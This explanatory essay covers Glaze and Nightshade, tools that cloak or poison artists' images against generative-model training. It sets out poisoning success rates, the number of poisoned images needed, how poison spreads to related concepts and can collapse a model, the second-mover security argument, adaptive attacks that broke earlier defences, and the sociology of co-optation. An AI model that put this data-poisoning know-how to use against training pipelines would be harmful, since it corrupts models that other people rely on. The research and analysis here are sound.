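For each attacked concept, Shan and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures from the poisoned model and used CLIP to sort them by subject or style. They counted each picture that CLIP put in the wrong category as a success for the attack. With clean models, CLIP put fewer than 8% of pictures in the wrong category. The team also paid 185 people to rate how well pictures matched their prompts.

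With 50 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 70% to 80% of the time, and with 200 it succeeded more than 84% of the time. Mislabelling took more than five times as many images to do as well. Even when a poisoned model drew the right subject, it often drew it badly, and one dog had six legs. After 25 poisoned images, raters considered only 40% of the pictures with the right subject usable, and after 50 only 20%.

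The attack still worked fairly well under less convenient conditions. An artist can't know which model a trainer will use, so the team computed the poison on one of the four models and used it to train another. With 200 poisoned images, the attack's success rate ranged from 72% to 90%, depending on the pair of models. Longer prompts such as "a dog in Amazon rainforest" made almost no difference.

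The figures for the three existing models are harder to interpret. Those models had learned each concept from an average of 986,000 related pictures, and 200 poisoned images could undo it, but the update that introduced the poison contained far fewer clean pictures of the concept. If dogs were as common in the update as in LAION-Aesthetic, only about 100 of its 100,000 new pictures had "dog" in the caption, half the number of poisoned images. At the same rate, an update with 50 million pictures would include about 50,000 clean pictures of dogs.

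#### Spread to related concepts

If the poison affected only the exact word, a trainer could avoid it by replacing "dog" with "big puppy" in users' prompts. To test whether it also affects related concepts, Shan and colleagues poisoned one concept in Stable Diffusion XL and tested others at increasing distances from it, as measured by the text encoder. A distance of zero is the poisoned concept itself. The last three columns give the attack's success rate.

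| Distance from the poisoned concept | Number of concepts | 100 poisoned images | 200 poisoned images | 300 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

Poisoning "dog" degrades closely related concepts such as "puppy" almost as much as "dog" itself, but doesn't affect the great majority of concepts. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes the spread to related concepts sharing structure inside the model.

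Poisoning one concept can also damage related prompts, even when the text encoder does not record the association. After the team poisoned "fantasy art", the model failed on "a painting by Michael Whelan", a well-known fantasy painter, although it could still imitate Van Gogh. The team also poisoned art styles one at a time and asked for paintings by 195 artists without mentioning the style, for instance a painting by Picasso after poisoning cubism. With 200 poisoned images, more than 91% of the attempts failed. Glaze can't help artists whom base models can already imitate by name, but if enough people poison the style they work in, an updated model may lose that ability.

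#### Collapse of the whole model

Many people could attack one model at once, each choosing a different concept. To simulate this, Shan and colleagues poisoned Stable Diffusion XL with 100 images for each of a growing number of randomly chosen nouns. They tracked two standard scores on prompts unrelated to the attacks. The alignment score measures how well images match their prompts (higher is better). FID measures how far a set of generated images differs from real ones (lower is better).

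The clean model scored 0.33 for alignment and 15.0 for FID. With 250 concepts poisoned, it scored 0.24 and 39.6, worse than a generator from 2017, which scored 0.26 and 35.5. With 500 poisoned, it scored 0.21 and 47.4, close to the 0.20 and 49.4 of a program that outputs random noise, and even the prompts "a person" and "a painting" produced what looked like noise. Shan and colleagues suspect that so many mismatched pairs of captions and features damage the part of the model that links words to pictures, but they left the cause to later research.

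The collapse took 25,000 poisoned images, 100 for each of 250 concepts. If the update used the same 100,000 clean images as the other tests, one training image in five was poisoned, the same share that older attacks needed to make a classifier worse in general. The model trained from scratch on a million images needed 500 poisoned concepts, or 50,000 images (about 5% of its data), to degrade as far. Spoiling one concept takes few images, but nothing in these tests suggests that a few can ruin a whole model.

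### How many images a large model would take

Shan and colleagues also measured how the amount of poison needed grows with the amount of clean data. Using the model they trained from scratch, they kept adding clean pictures related to a concept and counted how many poisoned images it took to reach 90% success. That number rose linearly, averaging about 2% of the clean pictures related to the concept.

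This model saw 2,260 clean pictures for a typical concept, and 2% of that is about 45 poisoned images. For a concept with 240,000 clean pictures, the upper limit for most nouns in LAION-Aesthetic, 2% is 4,800. The second figure is an extrapolation, because the team measured the ratio on a model trained on a million pictures and nobody has checked whether the ratio holds for one trained on hundreds of millions. It is also probably too low for most everyday words, because the 2% applies to all the clean pictures related to a concept, while the 240,000 counts only those whose captions contain the word. The table below applies the ratio to the fuller count for five common prompt words.

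| Concept | Clean pictures with the word | Clean pictures including related words | Poisoned images needed at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 52,000 | 72,000 | 1,400 |
| Fantasy | 240,000 | 282,000 | 5,600 |
| Dragon | 294,000 | 624,000 | 12,500 |
| Night | 1.3 million | 10.1 million | 203,000 |
| Portrait | 1.0 million | 19.7 million | 394,000 |

Zhao's estimate was consistent with the upper rows. He said in October 2023 that an attacker would need thousands of poisoned images to do real damage to the larger models (Muffett, 2023, *This new data poisoning tool lets artists fight back against generative AI*). All these numbers apply only if the poison reaches the model intact. Shan and colleagues report that several filters, and later training on clean pictures, weakened it only a little. But the developers of LightShed, a 2025 program for finding and removing such perturbations, concluded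 that neither Glaze nor Nightshade can reliably stop training (University of Cambridge, 2025, *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say*).

### Poisoning as a joint effort

No illustrator paints 5,000 dragons, let alone 12,500, so poisoning a large model takes many artists acting together. The public version of Nightshade coordinates them through tags. When an artist supplies a picture, the program suggests a one-word tag for its main subject, which she can correct. According to the University of Chicago guide, the program should alter every picture with the same tag in the same way, so that all pictures of cars shift towards cows, for example. Artists who poison pictures of cars then reinforce one another even if they have never met. The guide tells artists to choose one specific word ("supergirl" is better than "girl" for a picture of Supergirl) and to put it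 in the alt text or caption, or at least somewhere near the picture.

An artist's use of Nightshade differs from the laboratory tests in ways that probably weaken the poison. The team could search a large collection for captions close to the target word, while an artist has only her own pictures and the captions that suit them. She can also lower the intensity to keep the changes faint. She may well run Glaze afterwards, as the lab recommends for anyone who wants both kinds of protection, although according to the guide the two programs interfere with each other somewhat.

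Companies can organise more easily than freelancers. Shan and colleagues suggest that Disney could poison its pictures of Cinderella and agree with other studios on how to poison pictures of mermaids. They report that people downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days, and that several companies in creative industries then began talks with the lab about using it on their own work.

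Others could use the same method for purposes unrelated to consent. According to Keegan, the team discussed the example of a carmaker that poisons "luxury cars" so that generators draw Teslas. Shan compared the danger to digital rights management, a copy-protection technology that guards creators' work but that companies have also misused. Shan accepted some unintended harm in exchange for giving artists a way to fight back.

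## The security objection: the side that moves second

An artist can't change the cloak on a copy of her painting that someone has already downloaded. A forger with that copy can wait years, find out how the cloak works, and only then decide how to train. Many security researchers think tools like Glaze are doomed for this reason, however good the perturbation, and they point to many earlier protections that failed in the same way.

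### The order of choices

Written as a game, the argument has two moves. The artist takes a picture $x$ and chooses a perturbation $\delta$ within the budget $p$. The forger then receives $x+\delta$ and chooses a method $m$, which may combine a way of cleaning the picture, a base model and a fine-tuning recipe. Let $Q(m, x+\delta)$ stand for how badly the imitation turns out. The artist wants $Q$ to be high and the forger wants it low. Because the forger chooses last, the best the artist can secure is

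$$\max_{|\delta|<p}\ \min_{m\in M}\ Q(m,\ x+\delta)$$

where $M$ is the set of methods open to the forger. For each perturbation, the forger finds the method that defeats it most thoroughly, and the artist can only pick the perturbation that comes off least badly.

Suppose there are only two cloaks and two training methods. Cloak A ruins training by method 1 but does nothing against method 2, and cloak B does the reverse. If the artist chooses a cloak first, the forger can always pick the method it doesn't stop. The artist could always block the forger if the forger had to choose first. Security researchers call this the second-mover advantage.

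The formula also explains how a tool can do well in its makers' tests and badly afterwards. Makers measure $Q$ against one method or a few that they picked. The lowest $Q$ over those methods is at least as high as the lowest over all of $M$, so their figure is an upper bound on the real protection.

$M$ also grows over time, because forgers keep the old methods and gain new ones. The protection on a picture posted in 2023 can therefore only weaken. For example, Hönig, Rando and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* (2024) that ordinary image-processing tools could undo Glaze, and the SAND Lab responded with version 2.1. An artist can run the new version on her old work and replace the pictures on her own site, but a copy on a forger's disk keeps its old cloak.

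Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, made the argument in its fullest form and added a second handicap for people who use protection tools. A tool has to be easy to get, or few people would use it, so a trainer can get it too and run it on any pictures at hand. The trainer's model stays private, so the people whose pictures it learns from never find out whether their perturbations worked. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also deny that the two sides are in an arms race, with each new attack met by a new defence. A trainer who gets past one year's cloaks can keep using that year's pictures and ignore everything posted later.

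*Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator* (Liu, Wang and Gao, 2024) treats protection as a Stackelberg game, in which the protector commits to a move and the forger then responds. The paper proves that the protector has a best opening move, provided that the forger picks from one fixed family of models whose weights stay within set limits. The proof does not establish that this move protects much, and in practice a forger can use models outside that family.

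### Defences that failed when attackers adapted

Much of the evidence comes from research on adversarial examples, which are pictures altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a trained classifier mislabel them. There, the company running the classifier commits first by releasing a hardened model, and the attacker then alters the pixels. Artists make the same kind of alteration, but they have to commit first. How well hardened classifiers have resisted attack is therefore a better guide to artists' prospects than how well the attacks have worked.

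Methods for detecting altered pictures have a poor record against attackers who know about them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten such methods from seven papers and evaded them all. One method trained a classifier of handwritten digits to put altered pictures in a separate category. It caught 98.5% of them when the attacker did not know about it. When Carlini and Wagner designed their attack for this classifier, they succeeded every time, with alterations only about 10% larger than those needed to fool the original classifier.

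This kind of test is called an adaptive evaluation, because the attacker knows the defence and designs an attack for it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested nine defences this way, all accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them worked largely by making it hard to calculate which way to change each pixel. Athalye and colleagues approximated the calculation and broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. They also explain that the attacker has the advantage because one successful attack is enough, while a defender has to show that none exists.

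Defenders adopted adaptive tests, at least formally. Hardly any new defences came with them in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they examined from three leading conferences. Many of the developers had tested their defence with an attack built for an earlier one, without working out how to adapt it. Breaking the defences required no new techniques, but no single attack would have beaten all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so their result is not a failure rate for the whole field, but they did report on every defence they selected. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a study of attacks that hide instructions in material an AI model reads, reports that many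 academic evaluations of defences still rely on attacks that do not adapt.

Tools for protecting pictures have the same gap. In *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) surveyed protective perturbations of all kinds and graded the countermeasures that each had survived. They rated 11 of the 15 training-time protections against image generators, including Glaze and Nightshade, as "non-adaptive". That is a little harsh on the SAND Lab, which tested both programs against several countermeasures. But the lab chose those countermeasures itself, and Tramèr and colleagues showed that such tests can prove little.

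### Face cloaks

The closest precedent for Glaze is Fawkes, the SAND Lab's face cloak, and its first results were just as strong. *Fawkes* (2020), the paper that introduced it, reports that its sturdiest cloaks protected people at least 95% of the time, even when the face recogniser and the cloaking program used different feature extractors. The lab also uploaded 50 cloaked photographs of one team member to commercial services run by Microsoft, Amazon and Face++, then asked them to identify 32 ordinary photographs of the same person. Normal cloaks defeated Microsoft's service every time and Amazon's 34% of the time, but never defeated Face++. The sturdier cloaks, computed on an extractor the lab had trained to resist perturbations, defeated all three every time.

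These were the services in use in 2020. *LowKey* (2021), which introduced a similar tool, warned that "specially engineered robust systems" might get round it, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues set out to build one. They used more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities, 20 of whom took turns as the user. Each time, they cloaked all the user's training photographs at the strongest setting and left the user's remaining photographs clean for testing. An ordinary recogniser failed on 55% to 77% of the users' test photographs, depending on the tool, compared with 8% for people who had not cloaked anything.

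The researchers then tried two ways of fighting back:

- **Adapting.** They ran the cloaking programs on photographs of half the celebrities and trained the recogniser to give the cloaked and clean versions the same name. Its error rate for cloaked users fell to that of the average user. They never needed the programs' source code, which suggests that keeping Glaze's code private gives only limited protection. They also trained a detector on 25 people and tried it on 20 others. It found 99.8% of the cloaked photographs, and 99.8% of the photographs that it flagged really were cloaked.
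- **Waiting.** A trainer who has never heard of cloaks may simply switch to a newer recogniser. The original Fawkes substantially raised the error rate of only one recogniser, the one that it had used to compute its cloaks. The update of April 2021 fooled its own target every time and carried over to several older recognisers, but it failed against MagFace, which had come out a month earlier. LowKey held against MagFace but failed against a recogniser that the team built from CLIP, OpenAI's image-and-text model.

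Upgrading the cloak did not protect people who had relied on the old one. When a user had cloaked half of their photographs with the first version of Fawkes and half with the update, the recogniser that the update had completely fooled had an error rate of only 6%. The CLIP recogniser was still vulnerable to perturbations designed for it, so someone could have written a new tool to defeat it, but that tool would have protected only photographs that nobody had collected yet.

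The experiment was simpler than real conditions because it used curated photographs and cloaked one person at a time. Identifying a cloaked face is also easier than copying a cloaked style in two respects. A recogniser can match a 30-year-old to photographs taken at 20, whereas most artists in the Glaze survey said that their style had changed. And a single clean photograph online can badly weaken a face cloak, while in the 2023 tests Glaze kept most of its rating when only a quarter of the forger's pictures were cloaked. As with faces, though, the cloak on an artwork stays the same while the models change.

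### Unlearnable images

A parallel line of research tries to make pictures useless for training classifiers. *Unlearnable Examples* (2021) proposed a perturbation called error-minimising noise, which makes each picture very easy to label during training. The model learns to rely on the noise as a shortcut and fails on clean pictures, which lack it.

Adversarial training removes the shortcut. At each step, the training program searches for the faint alteration that most confuses the model, and trains on the altered picture with its correct label. In symbols, it looks for model weights $\theta$ that solve

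$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{|\mu|\le\epsilon}\ \ell(x+\mu,\ y;\ \theta)\right]$$

where $y$ is the label, $\ell$ the model's error and $\mu$ an alteration no larger than $\epsilon$. The model learns to ignore anything that so faint an alteration could add or take away, which includes the protective noise.

*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) presented adversarial training as a principled defense against tampered training data. In response, *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) introduced protective noise designed to withstand adversarial training. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023) found that changing a few training settings was enough to learn from data protected by this noise too, although no method yet fully restored accuracy to the level achieved with clean data.

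*When Priors Backfire* (2026) reports that the protection is also weaker when the trainer starts from a model already trained on other pictures, as anyone who copies a style by fine-tuning does. The paper proposes a replacement noise that kept a pretrained classifier's accuracy close to random guessing under all but the heaviest JPEG compression.

*Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) proposes another replacement, FUSE, and compares it with four older protections against three published countermeasures. The pictures are tiny photographs in ten categories, so guessing would score 10%. The figures are the classifier's accuracy on clean pictures. The last column gives the highest of the three, which is the accuracy a trainer would get by choosing the best countermeasure.

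| Protection on the training pictures | Rebuilding the pictures | Detecting and cleaning | Projecting out the noise | Trainer's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 92.8% | 90.2% | 93.3% |
| Error-minimising noise | 91.4% | 88.0% | 65.2% | 91.4% |
| Linearly separable noise (LSP) | 91.2% | 64.3% | 88.0% | 91.2% |
| Autoregressive noise (AR) | 91.8% | 80.2% | 13.0% | 91.8% |
| One-pixel changes (OPS) | 89.0% | 78.8% | 87.9% | 89.0% |
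| FUSE | 12.2% | 25.1% | 10.5% | 25.1% |

Autoregressive noise works very well against projection but gives almost no protection against a trainer who rebuilds the pictures. FUSE does far better, but its developers could see all three countermeasures when they designed it, and nobody has yet had long to design a countermeasure to FUSE.

### What the argument leaves out

The formula assumes a forger who searches $M$ for the best method, and many will not bother. Ogbogu Kalu copied Hollie Mengert's style as a favour to a stranger. If her pictures had been cloaked and his first attempt had produced garbled images, he might have moved on to another artist. But the waiting strategy needs no determination, because a hobbyist who upgrades to the latest generator may get past an old cloak without knowing it was there.

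The formula also leaves out cost. It treats a countermeasure that takes one click the same as one that takes a month, but Zhao's case for both programs is based on cost. Someone can accept that the forger always wins eventually and still think it is worthwhile to make forgery harder.

Nightshade complicates the order of moves, because artists can also see the other side's work before they respond. Once a company has released a base model, the weights on people's computers do not change, so artists can study its encoder and compute poison against it, aimed at the next model. The trainer still moves last for any given batch of pictures, and can filter or clean them, but must do so before training because a poisoned model is so hard to repair. Ignoring new pictures is much worse for a trainer of image generators than for a face-recognition company. Faces change slowly, while a generator trained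 on nothing posted since 2023 will lack information about how later products, celebrities and fashions look.

### First movers that hold

The side that moves first can still win. An encrypted message cannot be changed once it is sent, and an eavesdropper can store it for decades and try every method invented in the meantime. Good encryption can survive this because the sender and the recipient share a key that the eavesdropper lacks. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues considered a similar idea for cloaks, in which each user's perturbations would depend on a secret random choice, so that a model trained to resist one person's cloaks would not resist another's. They called the design of such a tool an open problem, and expected a better recogniser to defeat it anyway. An artist's style, unlike a secret message, also has to be visible to clients, so everything that makes it recognisable is in the file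 for anyone to use without a key.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues are more hopeful, because the gap between what people see in a picture and what models compute from it has persisted through a decade of new model designs. Their view is compatible with the results on faces, because although some perturbation will probably always mislead the newest model, it may not be the one already in the file.

Adversarial training partly held up even though attackers moved second. It was one of the two defences in the 2018 study that did not depend on hiding the calculation. Its designers trained a classifier against the strongest attacks they could generate, and it still labelled 47% of the attacked pictures correctly. Artists' tools could in principle do the same by computing each perturbation against the trainer's best reply, although nobody can calculate the best reply over all possible models.

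Since 2024, two groups have tried to prove that a protection will hold. In *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) sought an upper limit on the accuracy any classifier could reach by training on a protected set of pictures. They could not calculate this for every classifier, so they derived a limit that holds with high probability for classifiers whose weights are close to those of a stand-in model trained by the protector. They also designed perturbations that lower this limit by up to 18.9% on a large collection of photographs. The restriction is a major one, because the guarantee does not cover a trainer whose model ends up with weights further away. Wang and colleagues also showed that older protections are fragile. Error-minimising noise had reduced one classifier to about 10% accuracy, but fine-tuning it on 5% to 10% of the clean training pictures restored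 its accuracy to nearly 80% with only tiny changes to its weights.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, took a route that does not depend on the trainer's model. The Bayes error is the share of mistakes that even a perfect classifier would make, because some pictures could belong to more than one category:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[1-\max_c\, p(c\mid x)\right]$$

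where $p(c\mid x)$ is the probability that picture $x$ belongs to category $c$. Their program nudges pictures towards the regions where categories overlap, and they prove that their estimate of this error never ends up lower than it began. The proof does not promise an increase of any particular size. It also concerns the altered pictures, whereas what the trainer cares about is performance on clean ones.

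The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. A classifier trained only on clean pictures scored 91.2%. Adding an equal number of pictures with an earlier kind of protection raised the score to 92.5%, while adding pictures protected by the new method instead lowered it to 69.7%. A trainer who could tell the clean pictures from the protected ones would presumably drop the protected half and return to 91.2%.

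Both guarantees are for classifiers, and neither covers an image generator learning a style. Protection can also be built into the generator, so that a model whose weights anyone can download refuses to use protected pictures. Whoever downloads the model then moves last and can try to train the protection out. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) made such a protection harder to remove, raising the further training needed from one pass to more than twenty. The paper describes the gain as "a delay on a single consumer GPU, not security", and advises people not to rely on it for any work that must not be edited.

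## The sociological objection: commerce absorbs its opponents

Even a cloak that no forger could remove might not get artists what they asked for. A protection that works costs companies money, and they may find it cheaper to make a deal with its makers, or with whoever owns the most pictures, than to defeat it. Sociologists and cultural critics have described such deals since the 1940s, mostly as defeats for the weaker side. They disagree about how this happens, and some doubt that the weaker side ever put up much opposition.

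### Two origins of the idea

In co-optation, an institution or market takes in its opponents' people, symbols or demands while keeping its own aims. The American sociologist Philip Selznick brought the word into social science with *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). He used it more narrowly, to mean bringing outsiders into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to head off a threat to its stability or survival. His case was the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that Congress created in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and improve farming in a poor part of the American South. The Authority needed local support, so it ran its farm programme through the state agricultural colleges, which were close to the Farm Bureau, the lobby of the better-off farmers.

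Ordinary farmers sat on local committees that helped hand out fertiliser but decided little. Selznick called this formal co-optation, because the Authority shared the work and the appearance of power but kept the power itself. The colleges gained real influence, mostly unannounced, which Selznick called informal co-optation. The Authority then gave up much of its plan to keep wide strips of public land around its reservoirs, and it sided with the colleges against other federal agencies that were trying to help poor farmers. Outsiders can therefore change the organisation that absorbs them, if they have something to withhold. Selznick regarded this as a danger to the organisation. *On Sustaining Research Agendas* (Hirsch, Baol and colleagues, 2015) reprints a talk for the book's fiftieth anniversary in which he warned against letting co-optation compromise too many of an organisation's good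 aims.

The Situationist International, a small group of artists and revolutionaries active from 1957 to 1972, described how advertisers, politicians and professors pick up radicals' words and images and use them to defend the way of life the radicals attacked. They called this recuperation, and it can happen without the radicals joining any institution. In *Captive Words* (1966), the Situationist Mustapha Khayati compared radical words to "partisans' weapons" that the enemy collects from the battlefield. He pointed to radical phrases in a Club Med brochure, and to Dada, the anti-art movement of the 1910s, nearly all of whose founders ended up in later art movements. But he also thought that nobody could absorb a word completely, since anyone could take it back and use it against those who had absorbed it.

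You can check Selznick's account against minutes and budgets, but recuperation concerns what things mean, so it is much harder to show whether it has happened.

### Punk, and how a protest becomes a product

In *Subculture* (1979), the British cultural theorist Dick Hebdige divides recuperation into two processes. In the first, manufacturers turn a subculture's signs, such as its clothes and music, into mass-produced goods. In the second, the press, the police and the courts redefine its members, either as harmless people much like everyone else or as exotic clowns whom no one needs to take seriously.

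Within about a year, businesses were selling punk as fashion and magazines were presenting punks as harmless. By the summer of 1977 people could buy punk clothes by mail order. In September *Cosmopolitan* reviewed a Zandra Rhodes couture collection with jewelled safety pins, and gave the moral as "To shock is chic". In October *Woman's Own* ran an article called "Punks and Mothers", with photographs of punks beside the family pool and playing with the dog. Hebdige also quotes the chairman of the record company EMI, who expected such rebels to become "wholly acceptable" eventually.

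Punks had no formal list of demands, but the musicians broadly wanted to play without polish or a record company's permission, and many of their songs attacked unemployment, the monarchy and the music business. Record companies gave them contracts. EMI signed the Sex Pistols in October 1976 and dropped them three months later, A&M signed and dropped them within about a week, and Virgin then kept them. The money went to record companies, designers and a few stars, and the Sex Pistols had to sue their manager, Malcolm McLaren, to get control of their earnings and recordings. According to Hebdige, punk also lost its power to shock.

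Punk's independent businesses outlasted the fashion for safety pins, though. The Manchester band Buzzcocks borrowed a few hundred pounds to release their own record in January 1977, and independent labels and shops followed. Hebdige does not treat such businesses as a betrayal, because a subculture of this kind expresses itself through things that people buy. He therefore thought it impossible to draw a firm line between creativity and commercial exploitation.

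Punk may also have been less of a revolt than it seemed. Buckingham (2019), in *Revisiting youth subcultures*, objects that Hebdige took punks to be essentially working class, when punk was "largely engineered by art-school entrepreneurs" such as McLaren and the designer Vivienne Westwood. If so, people with something to sell were part of punk from the start, and commerce did not capture it from outside.

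Hebdige's argument fits Glaze and Nightshade less well than it fits punk. A safety pin through the cheek stops shocking people once everyone has seen one in a magazine, but becoming fashionable doesn't stop a perturbation from working on an encoder. Nightshade even needs to be popular, since poisoning a large model takes many artists. Hebdige's point about how opponents are redefined applies better. A newspaper can present illustrators as enemies of progress or as plucky eccentrics, and either way it leaves out their complaint about consent.

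### Was there an opposition to absorb?

In *The Conquest of Cool*, the American critic Thomas Frank attacks what he calls "the co-optation theory", the usual story that an authentic counterculture threatened business in the 1960s and that business responded by mass-producing a fake one. Frank studied how people in advertising and menswear thought about their trades, and found that the dates don't fit the theory. Leaders of both industries were complaining about conformity, hierarchy and dull work in the late 1950s and early 1960s. They had settled on "youth" as the symbol of their own reforms several years before television and magazines discovered the hippies in 1967. Many of them then saw the counterculture as an ally and took up its imagery with enthusiasm.

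Frank also doubts that anyone could tell the real counterculture from the copy. The counterculture's heroes were rock stars under contract to companies, and its great moments happened on television and at concerts. The San Francisco Diggers, a radical theatre group, had already held a mock funeral for "Hippie, devoted son of mass media" in autumn 1967.

The reviewer for Salon (1997) replied that an idea may be subversive even if some businessmen like it, and that advertisements without rebels far outnumbered those with them. Given the first point, Frank's dates are good evidence that advertisers did not steal the idea of rebellion from the young, but they don't show whether the young were a threat to anyone. Frank's most useful remark for other cases is that some things are co-opted and others are not, and that hardly anyone had asked why.

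The Canadian philosophers Joseph Heath and Andrew Potter go further than Frank. In *The Rebel Sell*, Heath and Potter (2002) observe that by the end of the 1990s hostility to consumerism was one of the strongest cultural forces in North America, at every level of income, yet people were shopping more than ever. Their explanation, developed in a 2004 book of the same name, is that people buy things largely to stand out from others. Rebellious goods do this very well until other people copy them, and then the rebel has to buy something new, so rebellion sustains consumer spending. In a review also titled *The Rebel Sell*, Hamilton (2004) summarizes the book's central claim as that the counterculture fails to see how deeply it shares capitalism's individualism. One of the book's chief targets was *Adbusters*, an anti-advertising magazine that had started selling its own brand of running shoe.

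Heath and Potter argue that cultural rebellion of this kind doesn't threaten the system because "it is the system", a line that the blogger Tom Slee picked out as an uncomfortable truth. In *Rebel Sell Snarky-Tees*, Slee (2005) found their book both insightful and frustrating, and credited them with taking collective action problems seriously. In such a problem, each person gains by doing something that leaves everyone worse off when all of them do it. The usual cure is a rule that binds everyone, since gestures of personal refusal don't help.

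A company that pays for training pictures while its rivals scrape them for free puts itself at a disadvantage, so Heath and Potter's reasoning favours law over individual resistance. Poisoning also has a collective action problem. If it deters a company from scraping, every illustrator benefits, including those who never ran Nightshade, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. Glaze has much less of this problem, because artists who cloak their portfolios protect their own work.

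But artists are a poor example of Heath and Potter's pseudo-rebels. Figg (2008) points out in *The market for anti-consumerism* that Heath and Potter use "counterculture" very broadly, to cover movements, subcultures and lifestyles that reject mainstream society. But most illustrators want to keep selling their work in the mainstream market. Their dispute with AI companies is over money and control, and either side can win it.

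### Granting half of what critics ask

The French sociologists Luc Boltanski and Eve Chiapello describe protest as something employers learn from. Their article *The New Spirit of Capitalism* (Boltanski and Chiapello, 2006) begins by contrasting two decades in France. From 1968 to 1978, social movements were aggressive and unions very active, wage earners took a larger share of economic output, and employers had trouble controlling their workers. By the second period, 1985 to 1995, the social movements had almost vanished.

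*A New Spirit of Capitalism*, Budgen's review of an earlier book by Boltanski and Chiapello, sets out the four sources of anger at capitalism that they use to explain the change. People may demand liberation, reject a life that feels fake, condemn selfishness, or respond to suffering. The demands for liberation and authenticity came from bohemian circles in the nineteenth century, and they call these the artistic critique. The protests against selfishness and suffering came from the labour movement, and they call these the social critique.

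In May 1968 students and strikers voiced both critiques at once. French employers first answered the social critique with higher pay and more job security. When that proved expensive and the unrest went on, they turned to the artistic critique and offered autonomy, teamwork and flexible hours. Flexible work then let them take back much of the security. Employees who had wanted freedom got some of it, but those who had wanted protection lost the support of their old allies. The German weekly Jungle World similarly summarises the thesis as elites opening up to one critique at a time and so helping to split the left.

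Much of the evidence comes from management books, which are a better record of what consultants advised than of what firms did. Still, this is the most useful of these explanations for thinking about artists, because they too want different things: some want control over whether a company uses their work, some want credit, and some want pay. A company could satisfy one group cheaply, for instance with an opt-out form, and leave the others with fewer allies.

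### Organic food and fair trade

*Corporate Cooptation of Organic and Fair Trade Standards* (2010), by the sociologists Daniel Jaffee and Philip Howard, compares two food movements that tried to change business by writing standards for it. The paper examines how large firms took part in setting and renegotiating those standards.

The founders of organic farming wanted food grown without synthetic chemicals, and many of them also wanted small farms, local trade and decent treatment of workers. In the United States, Congress ordered a legal definition of organic food in 1990, and it took effect in 2002. The government's 1997 draft would have allowed genetic engineering, irradiation and sewage sludge, but the government dropped all three after more than a quarter of a million people and groups commented. In 2005 a federal court ruled against synthetic ingredients in processed organic food, in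 a case brought by a blueberry grower. Congress changed the law that same year to allow them, at the request of the industry's trade association. Certified farmers earned higher prices, and so did the food conglomerates that had bought organic brands. The standard never covered farm size, local trade or labour, and those demands faded.

Fair trade began in 1988, when Mexican coffee growers and Dutch campaigners launched a label that promised farmers a minimum price. Starbucks, threatened with protests outside its shops, started selling certified coffee in 2000, though it was only a small part of sales. The growers gained a much larger market, but for more than a decade the minimum for the standard grade of arabica stayed at $1.21 a pound, plus a small premium, while inflation reduced what that would buy. At the end of 2011 the main American certifier left the international system and opened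 its label to coffee from large plantations, the competitors the cooperatives had wanted protection from.

Jaffee and Howard report in *Who's The Fairest of Them All?* that the assembly of organised fair-trade producers in Latin America and the Caribbean responded by creating its own label, the Small Producer Symbol, which now competes with the others. Part of the movement left to start again, so its absorption was neither complete nor final.

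### File sharing and streaming

Napster, a program launched in 1999, let strangers copy music files from one another's computers. Its users wanted any song immediately and for free, and many resented paying for a whole album to get one track. The record companies sued Napster, which shut down its service in 2001, and then sued or threatened some 35,000 individual Americans. Even so, worldwide income from recorded music fell by roughly 40% between 1999 and 2014.

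A licensed version of what the downloaders had been doing brought it back. Spotify, whose co-founder Daniel Ek had briefly run the file-sharing program µTorrent, opened in 2008 and offered nearly everything, free with advertisements or for a monthly fee. Listeners got most of what they had wanted, but they lost files they could keep, copy and lend. The major labels got royalties and shares in Spotify. Warner sold its shares in 2018 for $504 million and said it would pass about a quarter of the money to its artists. Since 2024 Spotify has paid nothing for a track with fewer than 1,000 plays in the previous year.

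People sometimes offer this story as a model for AI, with scraping as the lawless phase and licences as the happy ending. In this comparison, AI trainers are in the position of the downloaders, who also took work without permission, and illustrators are in the position of the musicians. The musicians did get a licensed service, but the labels negotiated it, and the terms suited whoever owned a large catalogue.

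### Ad blocking and the toll gate

The closest precedent is Adblock Plus, a free browser add-on from 2006 that removed advertisements from web pages using public lists that volunteers maintained. People installed it to refuse advertisements because they found them annoying, wanted pages to load faster, or worried about tracking.

In 2011 the developer of Adblock Plus formed a company, Eyeo, with partners. That December Eyeo introduced a list of "Acceptable Ads" that the program would let through. To qualify, ads had to be clearly labeled, stay out of the way of the text and keep within a size limit. The setting was on by default, so users who wanted to keep blocking all ads had to switch it off. Most companies on the list paid nothing, but those that stood to gain more than 10 million extra views a month generally paid Eyeo 30% of the extra revenue. In 2015 the *Financial Times* reported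 that Google, Microsoft and Amazon were among the companies that paid.

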